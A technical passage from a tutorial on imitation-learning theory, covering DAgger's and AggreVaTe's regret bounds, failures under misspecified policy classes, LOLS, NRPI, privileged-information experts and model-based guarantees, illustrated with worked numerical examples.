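The proof of the main result, Theorem 4.1 in the 2011 paper, is very short if the expert never drives. Each diagonal entry is the loss of one policy on its own states, which is the quantity we want to be small. The smallest diagonal entry can't be larger than the average of the diagonal entries. By the definition of regret, that average is ε_N plus the average regret. So if γ_N is an upper limit on the average regret, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

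E[ ℓ(s, π̂_i) ] ≤ ε_N + γ_N, with s drawn from d_{π̂_i}

In the example, C has a loss of 0.2 on its own states, and the right-hand side is 0.37.

The argument does not depend on how the game works or how the visited states change with the policy, because online learning allows any sequence of loss functions. The remaining step is to make γ_N small. Retraining on all the data achieves a γ_N of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss is bounded and strongly convex in the policy's parameters (it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola). Other no-regret learners would also work, and a later section covers what they require.

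### When the expert shares the driving

The mixing weight β is optional. Ross and colleagues introduced it because the first few policies, trained on little data, may make many mistakes and fill the dataset with states that no later policy will visit. Letting the expert make some of the decisions keeps the early runs in more relevant states.

The price is that the training states are no longer quite the learner's own. A learner that drifts to the edge while an expert takes every second decision will usually be pulled back in time, so the data contain few of the situations it will face when it drives alone. Ross and colleagues bound the discrepancy by asking how likely it is that the expert never acts in a run. That probability is (1 − β_i)^T, which is at least 1 − Tβ_i. In those runs the states are exactly the learner's own, and in the others the proof assumes the worst. If ℓ_max is the largest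 possible loss, replacing the learner's states by the mixed states changes its expected loss by at most 2ℓ_max × min(1, Tβ_i). The full theorem is therefore

E[ ℓ(s, π̂) ] ≤ ε_N + γ_N + (2ℓ_max/N) × Σ min(1, Tβ_i), with the sum over i = 1, …, N

for some policy π̂ in the sequence, with s drawn from that policy's own states.

The last term is at most 2ℓ_max·T times the average of the β_i, so it goes to zero if that average does. If β is held at a fixed positive value, however small, the term remains. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, found the same kind of permanent penalty for a constant mixing rate in AggreVaTe, the later algorithm that learns from cost-to-go.

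If the expert is in control only in round 1, the sum equals 1 and the penalty is 2ℓ_max/N, which is a tenth of the largest loss after 20 rounds. Halving β every round gives a larger penalty. With T = 1,000, β stays above 1/T for ten rounds and the sum comes to about 12. After 20 rounds the penalty is then 1.2 times the largest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing. After 2,000 rounds it is about 1% of the largest loss. For any schedule that decays geometrically, β_i = (1 − α)^(i−1), the sum is roughly (log T + 1)/α at most, so the penalty is small once N is well above log T.

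### How many rounds, and what they buy

Ross and colleagues present four consequences of this result, Theorems 3.1 to 3.4. All four assume that the loss is bounded and strongly convex and that β decays at least geometrically, at a rate that doesn't depend on T. Each guarantees that the sequence contains a suitable policy. The numbers of rounds in the table omit constants, and ε̂_N is the hindsight error on the sampled runs, not on the true distributions.

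| Theorem | Runs per round | Rounds needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | unlimited | T, times log factors | loss on its own states ≤ ε_N + O(1/T) |
| 3.2 | unlimited | uT, times log factors | J(π̂) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε_N + O(1) |
| 3.3 | a fixed number | T² log(1/δ) | with probability 1 − δ, loss on its own states ≤ ε̂_N + O(1/T) |
| 3.4 | a fixed number | u²T² log(1/δ) | with probability 1 − δ, J(π̂) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε̂_N + O(1) |

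The uTε bound from the previous section (Theorem 2.2 in the paper) converts a low loss into a low total cost. About uT rounds bring the loss down to ε_N plus a term of order 1/(uT), and multiplying by uT gives uTε_N + O(1), where the O(1) is an extra cost that doesn't grow with the length of the task. If the task cost is never larger than the surrogate loss, Theorem 3.1 directly gives J(π̂) ≤ Tε_N + O(1), which doesn't include the expert's cost or u.

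For a lap of 1,000 decisions, T log T is about 7,000 rounds, roughly a thousandth of what SMILe's guarantee needs.

DAgger's cost bound is lower than cloning's bound of T²ε only if ε_N is less than (T/u)ε. Cloning's ε is a loss on the expert's states only, while ε_N is a loss on all the states the learners visited, which are usually more varied and harder to fit with one policy. With T = 100, u = 2 and ε = 0.001, cloning's bound is 10, and DAgger's is lower as long as ε_N is below 0.05 (ignoring the constant).

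The loss also has to be at least as large as the 0–1 loss, which can loosen the bound. For button presses one can use the hinge loss, which grows with the confidence of a wrong answer. Suppose a policy presses the wrong button in 5% of states, each time with a hinge loss of 4. These mistakes contribute 0.2 to the bound, compared with 0.05 under the 0–1 loss. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, add that when no policy in the class is perfect, minimising a convex loss like this can produce a very different policy from minimising the number of mistakes.

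The condition fails for joystick positions, because an output that is very slightly off has a 0–1 loss of 1 but a squared error of almost zero. Theorem 3.2 therefore does not cover a learner that minimises squared error. Li and Zhang (2023) fill this gap in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* by restating the theorem so that the loss can be the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. In this version, u is the most the total cost can rise per unit of distance when the expert takes over afterwards. The rest of the proof is unchanged. This u can still be large, because a tiny difference in steering near the edge of a track may decide whether the kart falls.

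### Learning from a finite number of laps

Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 assume that the learner's exact expected loss is known in each round, which would take infinitely many runs. In practice there are only m runs per round, so the average loss over them differs from the expected loss by chance. The finite-sample results account for this difference.

The runs are not independent of one another, because the policy that drives in round 5 came from the data of rounds 1 to 4. But by the time round 5 starts, the policy is fixed. Given everything that has happened so far, the difference between its expected loss and its loss on the next run is zero on average. Sequences of errors with this property are called *martingale differences*, and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits how far their average can stray from zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over all mN runs is at most

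ℓ_max × √( 2 log(1/δ) / (mN) )

This term is added to the bound of Theorem 4.1, with ε̂_N in place of ε_N. Each run counts as one sample, however many states it contains, because the states within a run depend heavily on one another.

With one lap per round, 20 rounds and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.55 times the largest loss. Reducing it to 1/T for T = 1,000 takes about 6 million laps, or 38 years of driving at five decisions a second. Ross and colleagues note that an analysis using the loss's strong convexity may need only about T log(T/δ) runs, or about 10,000 laps here.

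The finite-sample bound is more useful when read in terms of the losses measured during training. In each round, the current policy drives fresh laps, and we use the expert's labels to measure its loss before retraining. The average of these losses estimates the diagonal average in the earlier table. If the expert's share of the driving is negligible, the best policy's true loss is at most this average plus the sampling term, whatever the training algorithm. The no-regret property is needed only to predict in advance that the average will be close to the best the class can do.

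*Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, states that the improved bounds depend on no-regret and reduction assumptions and an achievable loss at the visited states, and that they do not guarantee finite-data performance. This is correct for absolute performance. Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 do hold for finite data, but only relative to ε̂_N, which is unknown until the run ends.

### Which of the policies is the good one?

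The theorems guarantee that the sequence contains a good policy, but they don't identify which one it is. DAgger therefore ends by comparing the policies on validation runs, which adds error. According to Cheng and Boots, the error from training on samples shrinks like 1/√(mN) as the rounds go on, but selecting the best policy adds an error of order 1/m that further rounds don't reduce.

The *mixture policy* avoids this choice by picking one of the N policies at random at the start of a run and following it to the end. Its expected cost is the average of the N policies' costs. The proof bounds that average before bounding the best policy's cost, so the same guarantee holds for the mixture. The policy has to be drawn only once per run. Drawing a new one at every decision, as SMILe does, produces runs that no single policy would produce, and the averaging argument no longer works.

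In practice, the mixture keeps the failures of the early rounds. If five of 20 policies fall off the track three times a lap and the other 15 never do, the mixture falls 0.75 times a lap on average. Bagnell recommends either the mixture or the policy that does best on validation, and adds that taking the final policy is often simplest and good enough.

The theorems do not cover that last habit, and Cheng and Boots built a small problem in which it fails. The problem has two decisions and starts in state 0. The learner must output the same number x both times, and its first action changes the state to 10x. The only cost is the squared difference between the state and the action at the second decision. The expert always outputs the current state, so it stays at 0 and has zero cost. The learner could match it with x = 0.

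Suppose the learner starts with x = 1 instead. The state moves to 10, where the expert's action is 10, so AggreVaTe retrains to x = 10. That takes the state to 100, and the next values of x are 55 and 220. DAgger with a squared loss also trains on the expert's action of 0 at the first decision, which slows the growth in x but doesn't stop it. Its values of x are 1, 5, 15 and 35, and the cost rises from 81 to almost 100,000. The guarantee still holds, but only because the sequence includes the first policy.

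Cheng and Boots trace the behaviour to a ratio, θ, which is the loss's sensitivity to the policy that gathers the data, divided by its curvature in the policy being trained. If θ is below 1, the last policy converges, and its excess loss shrinks like N^(2θ−2). If θ is above 1, AggreVaTe gets steadily worse on some problems, including this one.

### The added assumption about the policy class

The guarantees so far are relative to ε_N, which could be large. To get an absolute guarantee, Ross and colleagues also assume that for *any* distribution of inputs, some policy in the class has a surrogate loss of at most ε. The average loss over N rounds is the loss on one pooled distribution of states, so ε_N ≤ ε. In the limit of many rounds, DAgger then finds a policy with a loss of at most ε on the states it visits.

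In the straight-line example from the first section, the expert steered 0, 0 and 1 at zero, one and two metres from the centre. The line 0.5x − 0.25 is wrong by exactly 0.25 at each position, so its squared error is 1/16 for every mixture of the three, and the assumption holds with ε = 1/16. If the kart can also reach ten metres, where the expert still steers 1, the smallest ε for which the assumption holds rises to 16/81, about three times as large. Each additional state that the learner might reach can raise ε, even if a good policy would never go there.

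For pictures of a race track, "any distribution" covers a vast number of inputs, and Bagnell warns that the class may contain no learner that can handle all of them. Li and Zhang (2022) narrow the requirement to the worst-case mixture of states that the learner's own policies can generate. Even this requirement can be too strong. In the two-decision problem, the class contains a policy that matches the expert perfectly on its own states, yet ε_N grows without limit because it also includes the loss on the states that the bad policies visited. The "achievable loss at visited states" in *Physical AI* (2026) is therefore a real condition on the problem, and Li and Zhang remark that one usually has little control over it without a further assumption.

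### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three tasks, each for 20 rounds. In Super Tux Kart, each round added one lap of training data. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. SMILe's policy still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds, and the cloned policy did not improve with more laps of data. DAgger's steering also looked smoother than SMILe's.

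This is strong evidence for training on the learner's own states, since DAgger and cloning used the same features and the same linear rule. It is weaker evidence for the theorems. The bounds guarantee nothing useful at 20 rounds, where the sampling term alone is more than half of the largest loss, and Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover the squared steering error that the learner minimised. On one track, the program did far better than the theory guarantees.

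In Super Mario Bros., the program chose five times a second which of four buttons to press, based on 27,152 yes-or-no features of the recent screen images and Mario's state. Every round added 5,000 data points. The score was the average distance Mario travelled on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Cloning stagnated again. DAgger reached 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 when β halved every round, both about 70% of a stage. It also beat SMILe and every setting of SEARN tested.

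They suggest a reason for the small advantage of halving. Without the expert's help, the early policies leave Mario stuck in one place, and the dataset fills up with near-copies of the same situation. An expert that acts occasionally frees him, so the data cover the rest of the stage as well. The explanation is plausible, but a lead of 50 units is weak evidence when 3,030 was the best result from nine decay rates. The slowest decay, with β multiplied by 0.9 each round, learned much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended. This is consistent with the penalty for mixing, since the expert was still making about 13% of the decisions in round 20.

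As explained in the previous section, u is of order T in Mario, so the cost bound is weak there. DAgger still did much better than cloning. A worst-case bound only limits how badly a method can do, so two methods with similar bounds may perform very differently.

The handwriting task fits the theory more closely because its cost is the number of wrong letters. Disagreement with the correct label is therefore the true cost, and u is at most 1. The dataset has about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters, and the program reads each word from left to right. Ross and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times.

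| Method | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter read independently | 82% |
| Previous letter as a clue, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger | 85.5% |

DAgger made about an eighth fewer errors than the usual supervised training. The gain is modest because errors have little chance to compound in this problem. A word has eight letters on average, and only 26 of the 154 inputs depend on the previous guess, while the other 128 are the pixels of the current letter. In its most aggressive setting, SEARN replaces its whole policy in every round. That setting was unstable in the Mario game, but on this problem it did about as well as DAgger.

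The three experiments measured falls, distances and accuracies, not ε_N, the regret or u, so they don't show whether the bounds are tight or whether the assumption about the policy class held. DAgger also changes both where the labels come from and how often the learner retrains, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these two changes.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares two robot policies that differ in which states their labels came from. Each was trained on 26,373 labels with the same number of updates. The policy trained on states the teacher had reached succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes, while the one trained on states the student had reached succeeded in 87.8%. Training on the teacher's states with 111,555 labels, more than four times as many, raised success only to 78.8%. Three rounds of DAgger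 with that larger number of labels reached 90.7%. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, and the next two added about two percentage points each, with confidence intervals that just include zero.

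## What if no policy the learner can represent matches the expert?

DAgger doesn't assume that its class contains the expert, and its guarantee weakens as the hindsight error ε_N grows. The theorems don't guarantee that DAgger finds a policy about as good as the best one in the class. One reason is that ε_N measures how often a policy disagrees with the expert, regardless of how much each disagreement hurts performance. The other is that it measures this in the states that the algorithm's own policies visited, which a good policy might never reach.

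### The cliff

In their 2014 paper, Ross and Bagnell illustrate the problem with a car on a road beside a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert is very easy to imitate because it goes straight from then on. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

Some numbers show how badly this can turn out. Let T = 100, and suppose the expert drives at no cost. After a fall, every decision costs 1, whatever the driver does. The class contains only two policies:

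- The *cliff policy* turns off the road at the first opportunity and then goes straight. It disagrees with the expert once in 100 decisions, so its loss is 0.01. Its total cost is 99.
- The *careful policy* chooses a wrong action at 10% of its decisions. On the road, each mistake scrapes the kerb, which costs 1 and has no later effect. Its loss is 0.1 and its total cost is 10.

The cliff policy has a tenth of the careful policy's loss and about ten times its cost. Whether DAgger settles on it depends on where the learner starts, as the losses of both policies on each other's states show:

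| States visited by | Loss of cliff policy | Loss of careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff policy | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Careful policy | 1 | 0.1 |

If the learner starts with the cliff policy, nearly all its data comes from the bottom of the cliff, where the cliff policy always agrees with the expert. Every round of retraining therefore picks the cliff policy again. The regret is zero and ε_N is 0.01. DAgger's cost bound holds exactly, with u = 99 and uTε_N = 99, but the class contains a policy with a cost of only 10.

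If the expert drives in the first round, as in the kart experiment, the learner avoids the trap because all the data then comes from the road, where the cliff policy is always wrong. But this is specific to the example, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. The theorem's bound for the careful policy is 990, which is useless because no policy's total cost can exceed 100.

### Learning from the cost of actions

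AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) is Ross and Bagnell's remedy. It trains the learner on what an action leads to instead of whether the expert would have chosen it. Round i has these steps:

1. Pick a decision t between 1 and T at random.
2. Start a new run and let the current policy π̂_i make the first t − 1 decisions.
3. Interrupt it at decision t and try some action a, for example a random one.
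4. Let the expert make all the remaining decisions, and add up the costs from decision t onwards. The sum estimates the expert's cost-to-go, Q⋆(s, a).
5. Record the state, the time, the action and the sum. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are m such records, and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go on all the data.

As with DAgger, the expert may share the driving in step 2, and the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation runs.

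For a kart near the edge and pointing outwards, the recorded cost is 0 if the action in step 3 steers it inwards and 1 if the action holds the joystick straight. On a wide straight, the cost is 0 for both actions. DAgger's labels don't distinguish between these two situations.

One simple way to carry out step 6 is regression. The learner fits a function that predicts the recorded cost from the state, time and action, and its policy takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. This works even though each run tries only one action in one state.

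Collecting data for AggreVaTe is slow, because each training example may take a whole run. A lap of 1,000 decisions gives DAgger 1,000 labels but AggreVaTe only one. The expert must also be able to take over from any state the learner reaches. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then refining the result with AggreVaTe. Data collection is less of a problem in tasks such as handwriting recognition, where a program can often calculate the expert's cost-to-go quickly. Retraining on all the data is another burden, which *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) avoids by using gradient steps that suit neural networks.

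### The guarantee and its proof

AggreVaTe's loss in round i is the expert's expected cost-to-go after the policy's action:

ℓ_i(π) = E[ Q⋆(s, π(s)) ], with t random and s the state at decision t in round i

Let ε_regret be the learner's average regret on these losses. Let ε_class be the smallest average, over all N rounds, that any one policy in the class achieves for

E[ Q⋆(s, π(s)) − min over a of Q⋆(s, a) ]

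This is the extra cost of the policy's action compared with the best action available in that state. Theorem 2.1 in the 2014 paper then states that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π⋆) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + O( Q_max·T·log T / (αN) )

Here π̂ is the best policy in the sequence and Q_max is the expert's largest cost-to-go. The last term accounts for the expert choosing a share of the actions, a share that decays at least as fast as (1 − α)^(i−1).

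The proof starts from the chain of hybrid policies in which the learner acts first and the expert finishes. DAgger's analysis replaced each link in the chain with u times the chance of disagreement. AggreVaTe's analysis keeps the links as they are, which gives an equality:

J(π̂_i) − J(π⋆) = T × E[ Q⋆(s, π̂_i(s)) − Q⋆(s, π⋆(s)) ], with s drawn from the states of π̂_i

Averaging both sides over the N rounds makes the left side the extra cost of the mixture policy. On the right, the first term becomes the learner's average loss, which by the definition of regret equals the average loss of the best fixed policy plus ε_regret. The expert's action can't have a lower cost-to-go than the best action, so replacing Q⋆(s, π⋆(s)) with the minimum over actions can only raise the right side, which gives an upper bound of T(ε_class + ε_regret). The best policy in the sequence costs no more than the mixture,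 so the bound holds for it too.

The extra term disappears as N grows, but perhaps slowly. If the expert controls the system only in the first round, the proof bounds the term by 2T·Q_max/N. With T = 100 and Q_max = 100, this bound falls to 1 after 20,000 rounds.

The replacement at the end of the proof also obscures a strength of AggreVaTe. Cheng and Boots define ε_class relative to the expert's own action instead of the best one. It can then be negative, because some policy in the class may choose better actions than an imperfect expert. They therefore view AggreVaTe as one approximate step of improvement on the expert. A learner that minimises disagreement with the expert has no such opportunity to improve on it, because the expert's loss is always zero.

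The cliff example now comes out differently. These are the expected extra costs of each policy's action at a random decision:

| States visited by | Cliff policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff policy | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Careful policy | 49.5 | 0.1 |

In the first row, only the first decision matters, because all actions cost the same once the car is at the bottom of the cliff. That decision comes up one time in 100, and driving off at that point adds 99 to the cost. In the second row, the car is always on the road, and driving off at decision t adds 100 − t, which averages 49.5.

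A learner that starts with the cliff policy now switches to the careful one after a single round and keeps it. Multiplying the diagonal entries by T gives 99 and 10, the true costs of the two policies. After 20 rounds, the mixture has an expected cost of 14.45, which equals the theorem's bound when the expert never drives.

### Error reductions and regret reductions

Ross and Bagnell describe DAgger as an *error reduction* and AggreVaTe as a *regret reduction*. An error reduction turns a low loss on the simple problem into good performance on the hard one. But even a perfect learner may be unable to achieve a low loss. Suppose an expert randomly passes a traffic island on the left or the right, which are equally good. Any policy disagrees with the expert half the time at the island, so a bound based on disagreement is poor whatever the learner does.

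A regret reduction first subtracts the loss of the best possible predictor. In the example, both sides have the same cost-to-go, so a policy that always goes left has no excess cost. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (2015) calls a reduction *consistent* if an optimal solution to the simple problem always yields an optimal solution to the hard one, and notes that error reductions generally aren't. The regret in a regret reduction is regret in the statistical sense, so it corresponds to ε_class, whereas ε_regret is the regret of online learning.

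Theorem 2.2 applies this to the version of AggreVaTe that uses regression on finite data. If the algorithm explores actions uniformly at random and collects m records per round, then with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π̂) ≤ J(π⋆) + 2√|A| · T · √( ε̂_class + ε̂_regret + O(√(log(1/δ)/(Nm))) )

plus the same vanishing term as before. |A| is the number of actions, and both errors now refer to the squared error in predicting cost-to-go. The factor of 2 arises because the policy picks the action with the lowest prediction. If that action is really worse than another, the predictions for the two must be wrong by at least the true difference between them. The other factors come from converting an average squared error over all actions into the largest error on any one of them.

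The bound shrinks slowly as the squared-error regret falls, because it depends on the regret's square root. With four actions, T = 100 and a regret of 0.01, the learner's total cost may exceed the expert's by up to 40. Lowering that limit to 4 requires a regret a hundred times smaller. The sampling term is a square root within a square root, so reducing its contribution tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. Ross and Bagnell point out that some other methods of training on costs avoid the outer square root.

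### Two roads to the same place

AggreVaTe assumes that the expert will finish the run, but in use the learner has to. Ross and Bagnell give another driving example to show how this can go wrong. A short road to the goal runs along a narrow strip with a cliff on either side, and a longer road is safe. The expert can drive the short road without trouble, but no policy in the class can, although some can drive the long road perfectly well.

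Suppose each decision costs 1 until the car arrives, and after a fall every remaining decision costs 1. With T = 100, the expert needs 20 decisions on the short road and would need 50 on the long one. Policy S chooses the short road and falls at the next decision, for a total cost of 100. Policy L chooses the long road and costs 50, but it too would fall if someone put it on the narrow strip. AggreVaTe's records give these extra costs, summed over a run:

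| States visited by | Policy S | Policy L |
|---|---|---|
| Policy S | 80 | 110 |
| Policy L | 0 | 30 |

S has the lower entry in both rows. At the fork the expert's cost-to-go is 20 by the short road and 50 by the long one, so L is penalized by 30 whichever policy has been driving. On the narrow strip both policies fall, which adds 80 to each. AggreVaTe therefore chooses S and has no regret, although the diagonal shows that L does better on its own states than S does on its own. The theorem still holds because ε_class includes the fall. Its bound is 20 + 80 = 100, which equals the cost of S.

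Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a general version of this failure in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (2015). If the expert always finishes the runs and is either suboptimal or outside the class, a learner can have no regret and still be arbitrarily worse than it would be with one decision changed. In the two-road example, changing the decision at the fork would halve the cost.

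Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), randomly chooses which policy finishes each run. It picks the expert with probability β and the current learned policy otherwise. With β = 0.5 and S as the current policy, the short road now has an expected cost of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, so the learner takes the long road. In this example, any β above 0.625 would lead the learner back to the short road and the cliff.

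The guarantee for LOLS limits a weighted sum of the gap between the learner and the expert and the gain available from changing single decisions. The learner either ends up close to the expert and hard to improve by such changes, or it is much better than the expert. Chang and colleagues tested this on dependency parsing, where a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The scores are the percentage of words that the program attached to the right parent:

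| Expert | Expert finishes | Mixture, β = 0.5 | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary choices | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The method in the first column is nearly AggreVaTe. The mixture performs only very slightly worse than it when the expert is optimal, and much better when the expert is bad. This experiment varies how good the expert is, but doesn't test an expert that no policy in the class can match, as in the two-road example.

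Neither remedy works in every case. Chang and colleagues construct problems in which any method that improves a policy one decision at a time needs on the order of 2^T updates to reach a policy that no single change improves. Asking the expert better questions doesn't always help either. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) studies an expert that reports its cost-to-go for any state and action. When the expert is outside the class, there are problems where the learner must query either the expert or the environment about as many times as the class has policies to find a nearly best one.

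### Letting the learner finish the run

NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), from the same 2014 paper, reverses the roles in AggreVaTe. The training states come from a supplied exploration distribution ν, with one distribution ν_t for each decision t, and the current policy finishes the run. In each round, the algorithm picks a random t, draws a state from ν_t, tries an action, records the cost that follows under the current policy, and updates that policy with a no-regret learner. The states could come from an expert's runs, an existing policy that needs improving, or knowledge of the task, so the method doesn't need an expert.

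At the fork, with S as the current policy, NRPI records a cost of 100 for the short road and 50 for the long one. It switches to the long road immediately.

Theorem 3.1 compares NRPI with *any* policy π′ in the class:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + T·ε_regret + T·Q_max·D(ν, π′)

Q_max is now the largest cost-to-go of the learned policies. D(ν, π′) measures how far ν is from the distribution of states that π′ visits. It is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between the state's two probabilities, averaged over the T decisions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.

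The proof takes the hybrids in the other order, with π′ acting first and the learned policy finishing. The difference in cost is then T times the expected difference, over the states π′ visits, between the learned policy's cost-to-go after its own action and after the action of π′. The training data comes from ν instead, and switching distributions adds at most Q_max·D(ν, π′) per decision. The remaining term is at most the regret, because π′ is one of the fixed policies against which regret is measured.

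This bound has no ε_class term. If ν matches the state distribution of the best policy in the class, NRPI performs as well as that policy in the limit, which neither DAgger nor AggreVaTe guarantees.

But the last term is very sensitive to errors in ν. With T = 100 and Q_max = 100, the term equals 10,000 × D. No policy's total cost can exceed 100, so the bound is useless unless D is below 0.01, and keeping the term under 10 requires D below 0.001. Suppose half of the samples from ν are distributed exactly like the states π′ visits, and the other half come from states it never visits. Then D is 1 and the term is 10,000, even though the algorithm has plenty of useful data.

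Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that earlier methods have a much better guarantee when the learner is compared with the optimal policy and observes the full state. That guarantee multiplies the training error by a mismatch coefficient, which would be only 2 in this example. The multiplication works because no action is better than the optimal policy's, so the error is never negative in any state. The best policy in a restricted class can be worse than the learner in some states and better in others, so errors in useless states can cancel out errors in useful ones.

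*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) gives a problem in which this cancellation is complete. Its ν gives some weight to states that no policy can reach from the start, and in those states the final rewards are reversed. Starting from ν, every fixed sequence of actions earns the same reward on average, so the learner cannot tell from these runs which sequence is right. The mismatch coefficient is only 6, yet any deterministic algorithm that returns a member of the class needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon. So NRPI's additive penalty is not just a result of loose analysis.

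The other difficulty is finding ν. Ross and Bagnell note that no known method can guarantee that ν converges to the states of an optimal policy in the class. Using the expert's states fails in the two-road example, because they lie on the narrow strip and include nothing that would teach a learner to drive the long road. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, therefore recommend covering the states of the best policy the learner can represent.

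### Experts that know more than the learner

A learner can fall short of the expert because its policy class is too small, as in the cases so far, or because it lacks information the expert has. A larger class doesn't help with missing information. In the Mario experiment of Ross and colleagues, the expert could read the game's internal state and the learner could not. If two situations look the same on the screen and the expert jumps in only one of them, every policy based only on the screen disagrees with the expert some of the time.

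The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between DAgger's distance and a full stage was due to missing information and how much to the linear rule. The stages were fairly easy for an average human player, who also sees only the screen, so the images contain enough information to play well. But a planner with more information may play in a way that no policy could copy from the images alone.

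In such cases, a learner that can represent every policy based on its own observations and trains with the logarithmic loss learns the average of the expert's behaviour over all the states that look the same to it (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*). This average can be much worse than a policy that ignores the expert.

In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed code that the agent must discover. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every time. The expert knows where the good door is and always opens it. A learner that copies the expert opens one of the three at random and gets −2/3 on average, while the best policy available to it learns the code and gets 1. Asking the expert for more labels doesn't help, because the labels are already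 correct.

Cost-to-go doesn't solve the problem either, as another of their examples shows. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor that runs from −10 to 10, with the goal at one end. The expert knows which end, but the agent can see only one step ahead. Imitating the expert produces a policy that steps left or right at random until it sees an end. This takes 81 steps on average, plus another 10 to reach the goal. Walking in one direction, and turning round if the goal isn't there, takes 19 steps on average.

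Suppose each step costs 1 and we train the agent with AggreVaTe. Whichever way the agent steps, the expert then walks straight to the goal. From any position, the average cost-to-go is 11 whether the agent steps left or right, so AggreVaTe gives the agent no reason to keep going in one direction. NRPI does give it one, provided that the agent keeps track of its position. Even when the randomly stepping policy finishes the run, it finds an end sooner if it starts further from the middle, so stepping outwards has the lower cost.

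The corridor also shows that AggreVaTe's theorems require s to be the full state, not only what the agent observes. A regression on the agent's observations can predict the average cost of 11 perfectly, with no regret, yet the agent still needs at least 19 steps on average, while the expert needs 10. The proof assumes that the expert's action is no better than the best single action in state s. This is false if s includes only what the agent observes, because the expert acts differently in states that look the same to the agent. When s is the full state, the agent's missing information counts towards ε_class.

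Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second policy to predict the expert's action from the learner's observations. Where the prediction is good, the learner imitates the expert, and elsewhere it learns from rewards. Another approach is to change the expert. According to *RAIL* (2026), a learner can match the expert exactly if the expert's action depends only on what the learner can observe. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) pushes the expert towards such behaviour by reducing its reward when its actions differ from the learner's. This is possible only when the expert is itself a program in training, and the expert may have to perform worse to be easier to copy.

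## What is guaranteed when the learner models its environment instead?

A learner that models its environment gets its labels from the environment instead of an expert, but any guarantee for it must relate its prediction errors to costs in the real system. Ross and Bagnell derived such guarantees in 2012 for a one-shot method that resembles behaviour cloning and for a version of DAgger.

In their setting, the learner knows what every action costs in every state, but not the *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities of the possible next states. No model in its class needs to be exact. The task runs forever, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

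J(π) = E[ C(s₁, a₁) + γ·C(s₂, a₂) + γ²·C(s₃, a₃) + … ]

If every cost is between 0 and 1, J(π) is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for γ = 0.9. We can also treat γ as the probability that a run continues after each decision, so a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) decisions on average. Let D_π be the distribution of the last state and action in such a run. Then J(π) is 1/(1 − γ) times the average cost under D_π, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the earlier horizon T.

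### The Batch method

Control engineers often build a model from one set of measurements and then design a controller for it. Ross and Bagnell call this *Batch*:

1. Draw m state-action pairs from an exploration distribution ν, and record the next state for each.
2. Find the model in the class that best predicts these transitions.
3. Plan with that model and the known costs, and return the resulting policy π̂.

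The analysis measures a model's error in a state-action pair by the *L1 distance* between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. This is a sum of absolute differences, as in NRPI's bound, so it ranges from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 2. If a model predicts that a kart will certainly stay on the track, but the kart falls off one time in ten, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

### From prediction error to cost

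The proof uses the same chain of hybrids as the earlier ones, but the policy π stays fixed and the environment changes. If R is a step the real system takes and M is a step the model simulates, the chain is MMM…, RMM…, RRM…, and so on. The hybrids' costs start at Ĵ(π), the total cost the model predicts for π, and approach the true cost J(π).

Neighbours in the chain differ in a single transition, which starts from a state that π reaches in the real system. The model simulates everything after it. The gap between neighbours is therefore the difference between two averages of the model's cost-to-go, one over the real next states and one over the predicted ones. This gap is at most half the L1 distance between the two next-state distributions times the range of the cost-to-go. That range is at most C_rng/(1 − γ), where C_rng is the highest cost minus the lowest. In the kart example with γ =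 0.9, the model is wrong about where the kart goes one time in ten, and being wrong can add at most 10, so the limit is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Adding up the discounted gaps gives

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ (H/2) × (average L1 error under D_π), with H = γ·C_rng/(1 − γ)²

H contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, once for the number of steps at which the model can be wrong and once as a bound on the harm from a single wrong step.

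Now compare the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π′:

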